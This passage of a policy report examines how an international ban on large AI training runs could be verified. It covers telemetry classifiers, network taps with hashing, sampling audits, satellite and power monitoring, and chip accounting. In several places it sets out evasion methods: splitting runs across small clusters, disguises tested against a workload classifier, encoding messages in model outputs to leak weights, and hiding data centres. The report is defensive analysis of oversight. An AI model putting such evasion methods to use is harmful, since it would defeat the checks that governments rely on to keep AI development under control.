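All these rates come from years when companies were free to look for better methods and had huge clusters for testing them. Under a ban that restricted research, progress would presumably slow. If the compute needed fell by only a fifth each year, a tenfold margin would last about ten years. This slowdown is the best argument for Article VIII. Without the article, governments would have to keep lowering the limits on both training and clusters, and MIRI's team expects that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The team doubts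 that anyone could monitor them and thinks it would be wrong to try.

Governments could also lower the limits as methods improve. Miotti would have countries review them at least once a year. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test new models to check whether the limits were still safe, and its director could tighten them immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China could each veto the change. Either might well do so if its companies had built their business around the old limit, so that limit could stay in place even after tests showed it was too high.

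### Getting round a limit on single runs

A cheater could divide a forbidden training run among many small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s together have just over 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. MIRI's draft would make this illegal, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, but each site would look like a small, legal cluster.

The obstacle is communication. In the usual method, each group of chips processes different data, and the groups combine their changes to the model's weights after every step. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and each change takes two bytes. A full set of changes is then 160 gigabits, which would take 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. If a step takes ten seconds of computing, the chips would be idle about 94 percent of the time. Exchanging changes only every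 500 steps would cut the idle time to about 3 percent, though the model might learn less from each step.

Training methods that need less communication therefore weaken a ban considerably, which is why Article VIII restricts research on them. They would also undermine a proposal for checking declared sites by slowing the links between groups of chips, so that the chips can serve customers but can't easily train a big model together. Scher lists as an open question whether this would still work with better distributed training.

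Reinforcement learning poses a different difficulty because the model makes many attempts at each task, which is a form of inference, and separate groups of chips can do this with little communication. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but a developer could still argue that not every discarded attempt belongs in the total.

The post-training limit also applies to each run separately. Ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be under the limit but add up to 9 × 10²³. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones, but runs just below 10²² need no approval, so a patient developer could do many of them. Adding up all the training a model and its predecessors had received would close this gap, if inspectors could trace which model came from which.

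Computation used to run a model is harder to limit than computation used to train it. In Ansari's hypothetical example, extra computation at the time of use made up for a hundredfold difference in training. The draft sets no FLOP limit on running old models. Its team thought this acceptable because, as of August 2025, existing AIs didn't obviously seem capable of doing much to create superintelligence.

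That judgement looks weaker now. In September 2026, Amodei gave the growing use of AI to build better AI as one of his reasons for slowing down. If permitted models can find better training methods, running them can move the line even when nobody trains anything. The draft would allow inspectors to check for prohibited research as well as prohibited training, but MIRI's team admits that it is much easier to detect someone creating a new AI than an old one doing dangerous work. This difficulty is also the team's main reason for stopping early, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a ban has to control its use everywhere, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

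### Harmless work forbidden, dangerous work allowed

A limit set in FLOP will forbid some harmless work and allow some dangerous work. Dozens of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale MIRI fears, so MIRI's draft would certainly forbid some harmless work. It would also allow dangerous work if somebody found a way to produce a dangerous model with less compute than the limit. Raising the limit would forbid less harmless work but allow more dangerous work.

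MIRI's team would accept wrongly forbidding many useful models because it thinks a country could permit them later, whereas nobody could undo the release of an uncontrolled superintelligence. The team says no other industry would tolerate a 10 percent chance of extinction. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts a figure near that, but much weaker for someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, because the losses from a ban are certain and would continue for as long as it did, perhaps decades.

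A ban would have major drawbacks. The team concedes that the world would give up beneficial capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Scher contrasts AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion around the time of the agreement, whereas Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. This exaggerates the difference, because annual sales and share value aren't comparable, but AI companies plainly have far more to lose than the makers of those chemicals did.

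Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Her criticism applies most directly to thresholds that single out a few large models for extra regulation. A ban with a very low threshold can work even if compute is a less reliable guide to risk, but it forbids more harmless work.

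A ban could also lead to overreach, because a system that tracks chips, monitors training and watches researchers could help an authoritarian government. MIRI's team replies that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. This reply assumes that someone controls the superintelligence, which the team doesn't think is possible with present methods. It should therefore persuade people who worry about misuse more than those who share the team's main fear.

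The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to defend. The team calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but argues that it is necessary in this case. The chief American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979, the US government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated the constitutional right to free speech, and the question is still open. A ban on publishing better training methods would raise the same question for a much larger field, in which most of the forbidden ideas would also have harmless uses.

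## Detecting banned training in declared data centres

Inspectors have their best chance of enforcing a compute limit at a declared site, because they know where the chips are and can attach instruments to them. But the site may be doing a huge amount of permitted work on the same hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's task into four questions:

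- Did the operator produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims?
- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require?
- Did the known data centres do any large-scale work that their operators left out of their declarations?
- Does anybody have a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips big enough to break the rules?

The operator of a declared data centre could describe every declared job truthfully and still run a banned one in secret. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which MIRI's draft would allow with approval. The verifier would have to confirm the run's size, check that it used approved techniques, and make sure the site's other chips weren't training something else. Finding hidden sites takes other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory.

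Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each a largely independent source of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would back each other up. But they expect that cheaters could get round the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

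Baker and colleagues also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The limit in MIRI's draft is lower, at about a month's work for 1,000 H100s, so a method that reliably catches those projects might still miss the smallest run that the draft forbids.

### How a workload classifier works

A workload classifier is a program that uses telemetry, meaning routine measurements such as a chip's power draw and memory use, to infer what kind of task the chip is running. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built one and then tried to fool it. Rahman works at MIRI, which wants the kind of ban that such a tool would help enforce, but he and Tajdari have invited other researchers to try to defeat their classifier.

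Their classifier uses nine readings, collected once a second through Nvidia's monitoring software. The readings cover how busy the chip's processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, the speeds of the processor and memory clocks, and how much data flows into and out of the chip over its link to the rest of the computer. None of them reveals a model's weights or training data. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, but one method that reads more detailed counters makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

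Training and ordinary use leave different traces because they involve different calculations. When a customer uses a model, the chips run a forward pass, which feeds the input through the network to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as processing it in ordinary use. Training also repeats the same cycle for hours, which can make power draw rise and fall regularly.

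Rahman and Tajdari regard energy use as the signal that is hardest for a cheater to suppress. This is right for a fixed amount of text, but the classifier has no data on how much text a chip has processed. A chip that serves three times as many customers might use as much energy as one that is training a model.

Other single measurements are ambiguous too. On one type of H100, 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic in the range typical of training. The classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari built it in four steps:

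1. They ran many known jobs, recorded the telemetry and labelled each record with the type of job.
2. They cut the records into short windows, 30 seconds long in the main test, and calculated 166 features of each window. These included averages, how much each reading varied, and how strongly the pattern repeated.
3. They used the labelled windows to train a random forest. This is a set of decision trees, 400 in this case, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The forest combines the trees' answers.
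4. They tested the forest on runs that they had kept out of its training.

The result for each window is a probability that the chip is training a model, so the user can choose the threshold for raising an alarm. A treaty inspector would probably set it low to miss fewer violations, and a cloud company would probably set it higher to avoid bothering honest customers.

### What the June 2026 experiment found

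The experiment covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, and 40 inference workloads. It also covered 19 workloads that had nothing to do with AI, such as cryptocurrency mining and physics simulations, although a table in the paper gives 16. Rahman and Tajdari ran these a total of 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia chip, which ranged from a laptop chip to the B200 used in big data centres. These were the main scores:

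| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows that the classifier labelled correctly | 98.2% |
| Recall | Share of training windows that it flagged | 98.9% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of other windows that it wrongly flagged | 3.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged windows that really were training | 97.4% |

Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for power readings alone, so a rate for nine readings together is useful. The precision figure would not apply to a real data centre, because more than half of the windows in the experiment came from training. If banned training were rare, a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

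The accuracy figure may also be slightly too high, because the classifier had apparently trained on other runs of many of the same jobs. When Rahman and Tajdari tested it on undisguised workloads with no runs in its training data, its average accuracy was 97.6 percent. When they trained it on any eight of the nine chip models, it was more than 99 percent accurate on the remaining one.

In each of five rounds, they then invented new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them, which produced 20 families of disguise. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had already seen. A real cheater would try something new, so the results for unfamiliar disguises matter more. The last column below gives the detection rates for disguises left out of the classifier's training.

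| Round | General type of disguise | Trained on ordinary work only | Trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with ordinary use | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining several disguises | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading the work across chips | 72–100% | 100% |
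| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the previous classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The results for several chips are the most encouraging for a ban, because nobody can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a reasonable time on one chip. Chips that train together also exchange data, which gives the classifier more to detect. But Rahman and Tajdari tried only four families of multi-chip disguise, on at most eight chips at once.

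In the last round, the hardest jobs to catch were small fine-tuning jobs hidden among a lot of ordinary use. Rahman and Tajdari describe this round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. Under a treaty, such access might be closer to normal. Governments would probably insist on examining any software that monitored their data centres, and could then practise evading it on a private copy.

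Still, a detection rate of 43 percent could be useful over a month, which contains 86,400 half-minute windows. If the rate held for every window, a chip that trained all month would trigger alarms in about 43 percent of them, compared with the 3 percent expected from permitted work. But a disguise that evades the classifier in one window may keep evading it all month.

Disguises also slow training down, because the chip spends part of its time on something else. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this would make evasion uneconomic at frontier scale. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much performance an attacker who knows the classifier would lose, leaving that to later work. A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept a slowdown that would deter a company.

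Rahman and Tajdari's tests were far from frontier scale. Each test ran on a single machine, and the biggest model they trained had 70 billion weights. They tested no chips from Google, AMD or Huawei, so their results don't show that the method would work in a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips. They also left out some common data-centre work, such as serving many users at once, so the false-alarm rate could be different at a busy site.

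A bigger problem is that the chips report the readings themselves. A cloud company can trust readings from its own machines when it monitors a customer, but a treaty verifier would be monitoring machines that belong to the suspect. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't forge the readings. Preventing forgery would require a tamper-resistant way to read the chip, signed messages to the verifier, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. They did not build any of these, and describe the remaining work as a hardware security problem.

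A meter outside the chip could provide a partial check. For 49 of the workloads, Rahman and Tajdari also measured a desktop computer's power use at the wall. During ordinary work, the two readings agreed well, with each extra watt reported by the chip matched by about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Several disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, and only the wall meter picked up the extra power use. It is less clear how well this would work in a building where one meter might cover thousands of chips.

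### Recording traffic so that nobody can rewrite it

Telemetry shows what a job resembles, but not exactly what it was. A verifier could learn more by having the operator keep records and checking some of them. Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by MIRI's technical governance team, describes how rivals could do this.

The verifier can't simply read all the records, because they contain trade secrets and customers' messages. The design therefore uses hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. An operator whose traffic has produced a certain hash therefore can't later substitute different traffic. The system would work like this:

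1. Taps on the cables into and out of a cluster copy the traffic, calculate hashes of it and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and a log of the jobs it came from.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared job again, and test whether it followed the rules.
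5. The verifier receives only a short verdict.

An operator that can't produce matching data fails the check. If the data match but rerunning the job gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya thinks the two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the device that would calculate the hashes, or fingerprints. A device belonging to the verifier could steal the operator's secrets, and the operator could alter the hashes. A chip that both sides trust might solve this, but Cankaya and colleagues note that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely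 simple devices.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for one with optical splitters, pieces of glass fibre that divide a beam of light into identical copies. When the verifier's device sends out a hash, the operator gets a copy and can check that nothing else was sent. When the operator's equipment forwards the hash, the verifier gets a copy too. Both sides can inspect a splitter with a microscope, since it contains no software or circuits.

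Storing a data centre's traffic seems affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of traffic from a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. They leave out the servers that would run the drives, but they also assume a very wasteful way of packaging the text, so the actual cost could well be lower.

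A hash that covers only a few words could leak them, because the verifier could hash millions of likely phrases and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that someone with a single specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing longer stretches of traffic together prevents this.

A more serious limitation is that taps at the edge of a cluster don't record what happens inside it. They make it harder to get the results of a secret project out, but they don't directly stop the project. For a site that only serves customers, Cankaya suggests putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips. A training run that needed thousands of chips would then have to send a lot of data between groups, and the taps would record it. A site with permission to train large models is harder to monitor, because the verifier would have to put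 the taps around the whole training cluster or tap the much faster links inside it.

A cheater could also hide a message in permitted traffic. Chips don't always produce the same answer twice, because tiny rounding differences can change which word a model picks, so the cheater could encode the message in the choice of words. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the biggest remaining gap. The best remedy is to make the answers exactly repeatable.

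### How many records to check

Running every job again would take about as much computing as the original work. The verifier can check a random sample instead. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose 1 percent of the records are false. The chance that 300 random checks all land on true ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the verifier has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters. If a fraction f of the records is false, the verifier needs about 3/f checks for the same 95 percent chance, which is 3,000 checks if one record in a thousand is false and 30,000 if one in ten thousand is.

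These numbers are quite favourable to a ban. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about 10²⁶ operations in a month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 1 percent of the month's computing, however many chips the operator used for it. If each record covered the same amount of computing, and the operator passed the run off as permitted work, checking 300 random records from that month would probably expose it. An inspector who sampled only once a year, from the whole year's records, would need to check about 3,800, because the run would be a smaller share of them.

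Increasing the number of checks by about half, from 300 to 459, raises the chance of detection from 95 to 99 percent. By the formula for deterrence, the threat of a penalty can then outweigh a prize up to 99 times as large as the penalty, instead of 19 times, provided that the checks come in time.

The formula also holds only if the records are complete and nobody can alter them. If an operator leaves a forbidden run out of its records altogether, f is zero, and no amount of sampling will find the run. Sampling also fails if the operator can rewrite a record after learning that the verifier has picked it, so the taps have to send their hashes before the verifier announces its choices.

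Each check must also recognise a false record when it examines one. If it does so only half the time, the chance that 300 checks will catch one falls from 95 to 78 percent. Checks can also flag honest work. If one honest job in 1,000 gives a different answer when the computers repeat it, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even very rare faults would produce frequent false alarms.

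Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that a model gives identical answers if it runs on the same hardware with the same software and the same number of requests at a time. To make jobs exactly repeatable, the operator would have to log all these conditions for every job. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes the answers of one of its leading models repeatable, supposedly with very little loss of speed.

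Both sides would also need to trust the computers that repeat the jobs. Cankaya suggests using at least three separate systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and releasing a verdict only if they agree. Within each system, a small secure computer would send the job to a powerful but less trustworthy machine without revealing the operator's claimed answer, so a dishonest machine couldn't copy that answer instead of doing the calculation.

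This method puts the most secrets at risk, because model weights, code and customers' messages all pass through machines, some of which belong to the verifier. Cankaya warns that leaks of even a few bits could matter. But the audit room might need only three racks of equipment, so guards could watch it much more closely than a whole data centre.

### Adding up the work

Compute accounting tests whether the records are complete. The verifier adds up the computing in all the declared jobs and compares the total with an estimate of how much computing the chips did. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the estimate comes from power meters and other sensors, and repeating some of the jobs confirms that the declarations are accurate. Any large difference between the two totals means that the chips did something the operator didn't report.

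It is hard to make the estimate precise enough. At the site with 100,000 H100s, a run at MIRI's limit takes only 1 percent of a month's computing, so an error of 2 or 3 percent could easily hide it. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 10 percent and be much easier to notice. The method therefore works best at small sites, or on small sections of large ones.

Chips almost never run at full speed, which makes precision even harder. They spend some time waiting for data, and how much depends on the job and the programmers' skill. An operator might claim that its permitted work was less efficient than it was and use the spare computing capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems: estimating how efficiently a given cluster could do a given job, and predicting how much power it would draw. The secrets at stake are less sensitive than in an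 audit room, but a company might not want a rival to know how busy and efficient its chips are.

Memory wiping is another way to limit hidden work. A large training run has to keep its half-finished model somewhere between steps. The verifier can fill a cluster's memory with random numbers and then ask for a few of them back within a strict time limit. If the operator has kept room for a hidden model, the cluster won't hold all the numbers, and fetching the missing ones from elsewhere would take too long. Cankaya estimates that a wipe would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips and hours for its built-in drives. The chips can't serve customers during the wipe.

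### What is ready to use

None of these methods is ready to police a treaty, though some are much closer than others.

| Method | Hardware needed | What exists | Not yet shown at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classifier | Ordinary chips with protection against forged readings | Working software, tested on up to eight chips | Large clusters, chips from other makers, secure readings |
| Taps and fingerprints | Splitters, hashing devices, storage | Commercial taps and a simulation | A complete device that withstands attack by a state |
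| Re-running samples | Isolated computers for each party | Software that repeats some AI jobs exactly | Audits between rivals who distrust each other's machines |
| Compute accounting | Power meters and other sensors | Outline designs | Estimates accurate to within about 1 percent |
| Memory wiping | A device that sends random data and times the replies | Early experiments | Fast wiping of a whole cluster |

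Network taps have the best commercial record. Cankaya points to the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and to about 100 American telecoms providers that have equipment for lawful wiretaps. These examples are good evidence that taps can handle heavy traffic, but weaker evidence that they would work for verifying a treaty, because an exchange that monitors its own network doesn't have to defend the equipment against a hostile government.

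The fingerprinting device is still mostly a design. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but they estimate that a site with 100,000 chips could send out 320,000 megabits per second. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because they would divide the traffic among many devices, and other researchers have built hardware that removes hidden signals from traffic at 100,000 megabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. Security experts would then have to spend much longer trying to break it.

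Cankaya hopes governments could install a complete system within weeks or months of deciding to, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. These are engineering targets rather than forecasts. The draft lists many open questions, including how to install the taps securely and what normal traffic at an AI data centre consists of.

Few people are working on these questions. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) describes a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible. According to Cankaya, the engineering firm Amodo Design has compared different kinds of network tap and run a first test of memory wiping.

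The layers that depend on people could start sooner. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, and both have precedents. But nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government, which could choose loyal staff and limit how many knew the secret.

David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, thinks in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let governments turn the data centres back on. This seems right, because it is much easier to confirm that a building is drawing almost no power than to confirm what 100,000 busy chips are calculating. Better tools would therefore make a ban cheaper as well as more reliable,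 since a treaty that closed data centres would cost far more than one that let them keep serving customers.

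## Finding undeclared chips, sites and research

Classifiers, network taps and audits work only at sites that inspectors know about. A government breaking a ban could avoid them all by building at a secret site, so its rivals would have to look for signs such as new buildings, waste heat, missing chips and staff who talk. Most of these signs get weaker as the project gets smaller, and some of the training runs that MIRI's draft treaty forbids are quite small.

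### How much power a hidden cluster draws

An H100 chip and its share of a server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, roughly as much as an average American home. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the non-profit research institute's guide to how it surveys data centres, other computing equipment adds about 14 percent. Cooling and power losses then typically add another 20 to 40 percent at full load.

| Number of H100s | Servers alone | Whole site |
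|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 kW | 28–33 kW |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1.8–2.1 MW |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 18–21 MW |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 180–210 MW |

MIRI's draft would leave up to sixteen H100s unregistered, and sixteen need about as much power as four electric cars charging at home. A thousand H100s would take a month to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Their servers would use some 900 megawatt-hours in that month, about what 85 American homes use in a year.

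The power needed for a given amount of computing depends on the chip. Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The figure is about 0.85 kilowatts at Colossus 2, the Memphis site that Epoch AI ranks first for computing capacity. A cheater with Huawei's chips would therefore need about two and a half times as much power for the same work, and would be a little easier to find.

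### What satellites can see

AI data centres produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outside, on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI looks for this equipment, as well as rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be just as big, but it usually has loading bays and lorries around its edges instead.

Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling. They identify the type of cooler, count the coolers and their fans, and use data on hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat the site can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. They expect four out of five of their estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But they once wrongly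 estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook one kind of cooler for another.

Construction is easier to spot than operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power at 1 to 3.6 years, so satellites have many chances to photograph a giant site before it is finished. Pictures of the foundations may show where the server racks will go. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100 MW project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. The developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame seems to have neared completion only in August.

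The same publication describes a case in which aerial photographs exposed a breach of the rules. xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis. In spring 2025, campaigners hired a plane and photographed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The case is encouraging for verification, but the turbines stood outdoors at a famous site, and the campaigners already knew where to look.

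Finding an unknown site is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to it, because data centres can look like other large buildings and automatic detection is still mostly an idea. Epoch AI's discoveries often start with a tip. Its researchers found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after a newspaper report told them which county to search. They sometimes find new sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft ones nearby, but a government hiding a data centre would presumably not build it near others.

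Some data centres also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Cloud cover can hide a site for weeks, and a determined state could build underground. Overhead images also don't show which chips are inside a building or what they are computing.

### The sizes that public surveys find

The computing equipment at the 96 sites in Epoch AI's survey ranges from under 50 MW to 1,037 MW per site and averages about 157 MW. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would use about a hundredth of that average.

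The survey's coverage has grown quickly, though progress may be slowing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the survey covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent for September 2026, when the survey had 86 sites. By 3 December, ten more sites had raised Epoch AI's estimate only to 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

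About half of the world's AI computing is thus missing from the best public survey, even though most owners are not hiding it. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants would do better. But the survey's researchers say they could miss many data centres below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of computing. A 100 MW site could contain 50,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

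Splitting a project across many sites would make it even harder to detect. If a cheater divided 100,000 H100s among 100 buildings, each building would draw only about 2 MW. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that scattered data centres will be able to train a large model together with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification would have to cover small sites too.

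Satellite imagery could therefore catch a government that builds a new site of 100 MW or more, especially if a tip narrows the search, and it could reveal that a declared site has grown beyond its declared size. It would probably miss 1,000 chips in an existing building, and it couldn't find 16. For these smaller violations, verifiers need to know where the chips went. Detection is less certain for clusters of 10,000 chips, which use about 20 MW. MIRI's team expects to find them fairly easily, but they are well inside the gap in Epoch AI's survey, so finding them would depend on other evidence.

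### Heat and electricity

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, so they can show whether a facility is operating as well as whether it exists. In December 2025, the satellite company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and said it revealed activity at the site in close to real time. SatVu was describing its own product. The mine is also among the largest data centres in the United States, so the image is weak evidence about whether thermal cameras could detect a 2 MW site.

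A bitcoin mine, like an AI data centre, is a building full of hot chips, so the heat from a suspicious site may have an innocent explanation. Steelworks and chemical plants give off a lot of heat too. A cheater could put a data centre beside one of them, or pump the heat into a lake or the sea, which Wasil and colleagues list among the ways to evade remote sensing.

Electricity supply is harder to disguise at a large site, because somebody has to build the connection. In Memphis, the local utility published a map of the substations for Colossus, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. Analysts could see a third substation about the size of the larger one and guess that it would also supply about 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. A verifier could look for similar evidence in planning applications, transformer orders and grid operators' readings.

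A rival government may publish none of these. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could steal grid data or install devices to measure the flow of power. They compare this to how economists used gaps between China's reported growth and its energy use to argue that the growth figures were exaggerated. Such comparisons work best for large discrepancies. In a region that uses 5,000 MW, a hidden site of 100,000 H100s would add about 4 percent to demand, which might be noticeable. A site of 1,000 H100s would add 0.04 percent, much less than the change in demand caused by warm weather on a single afternoon.

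A cheater could also keep a large site off the public grid by building it inside a power station or giving it its own gas turbines. Turbines need fuel and have visible exhaust stacks, so the site would still show signs of heavy power use. But a factory with its own generators might look much the same, and telling them apart would require a visit.

### Purchases of equipment

A hidden data centre also needs chips, fast network switches, transformers, pumps and chillers. Customs records might show a surplus of them, and banks might notice large payments to companies with no obvious business. Baker and colleagues point out that unusual ways of hiding a data centre need unusual suppliers. For instance, a state that put one underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built such a site, and the company's staff could report it.

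The smallest project that tracking chip sales could reveal depends mostly on what sellers have to report. An order for 1,000 H100s would stand out if manufacturers had to identify the final user of every chip. Without such a rule, it could pass as an ordinary cloud company's purchase, and an order for 16 would look like a university's.

Moving the hardware is easy. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 125 servers that hold 1,000 chips weigh about 16 tonnes and would fit in one or two lorries. Shell companies can hide who is buying, and a patient cheater could place many small orders. Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing from Blue Lantern, a programme in which American officials check buyers of defence equipment before licensing a sale, before shipment and after delivery. Checks after delivery seem the most valuable for AI chips, since a buyer can give its real name and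 still resell them.

### Counting chips from the factory

Chip accounting means tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre so that verifiers notice missing ones. At any time,

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in storage or transit − chips destroyed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. A hidden building may leave few signs, and a project can spread over many buildings, but it still needs chips. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors at a handful of factories could count nearly all new ones. Scher and Thiergart would then have inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips that arrived and install security cameras to make sure none left.

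The difficulty is counting chips precisely enough. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and chip makers have sold many more since. An accounting error of 0.1 percent of 15 million could hide 15 clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents each, and an error of 1 percent could hide 150.

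Chips wear out, so a cheater could also hide working ones by reporting them as scrapped. If owners reported scrapping 2 percent of that stock each year, that would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and some of those might still be running at an undeclared site. Inspectors would need to see the remains or supervise the destruction.

Chips already sold are harder to count than new ones. Even the estimate of 15 million relies on financial reports and analysts' guesses, because manufacturers often don't publish exact sales. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, intelligence agencies and police forces would have to find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, power monitoring, informants and inspections of suspicious sites. They would certainly miss some. These would matter less as they aged and failed,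 but for the first few years of a ban they would be the obvious hardware for a secret project.

### Smuggled and home-made chips

Smuggling under American export controls gives some idea of how many chips can disappear. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000, enough for 140 clusters of 1,000 chips each. The wide range is just as worrying for a verifier, because it reflects how little anyone knew about where the chips had gone.

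Individual cases can also be large enough to matter. In December 2025, American prosecutors said that one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, partly by replacing the labels. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart give a cluster of that size as an example of one small enough to overlook but big enough to contribute to a large training run.

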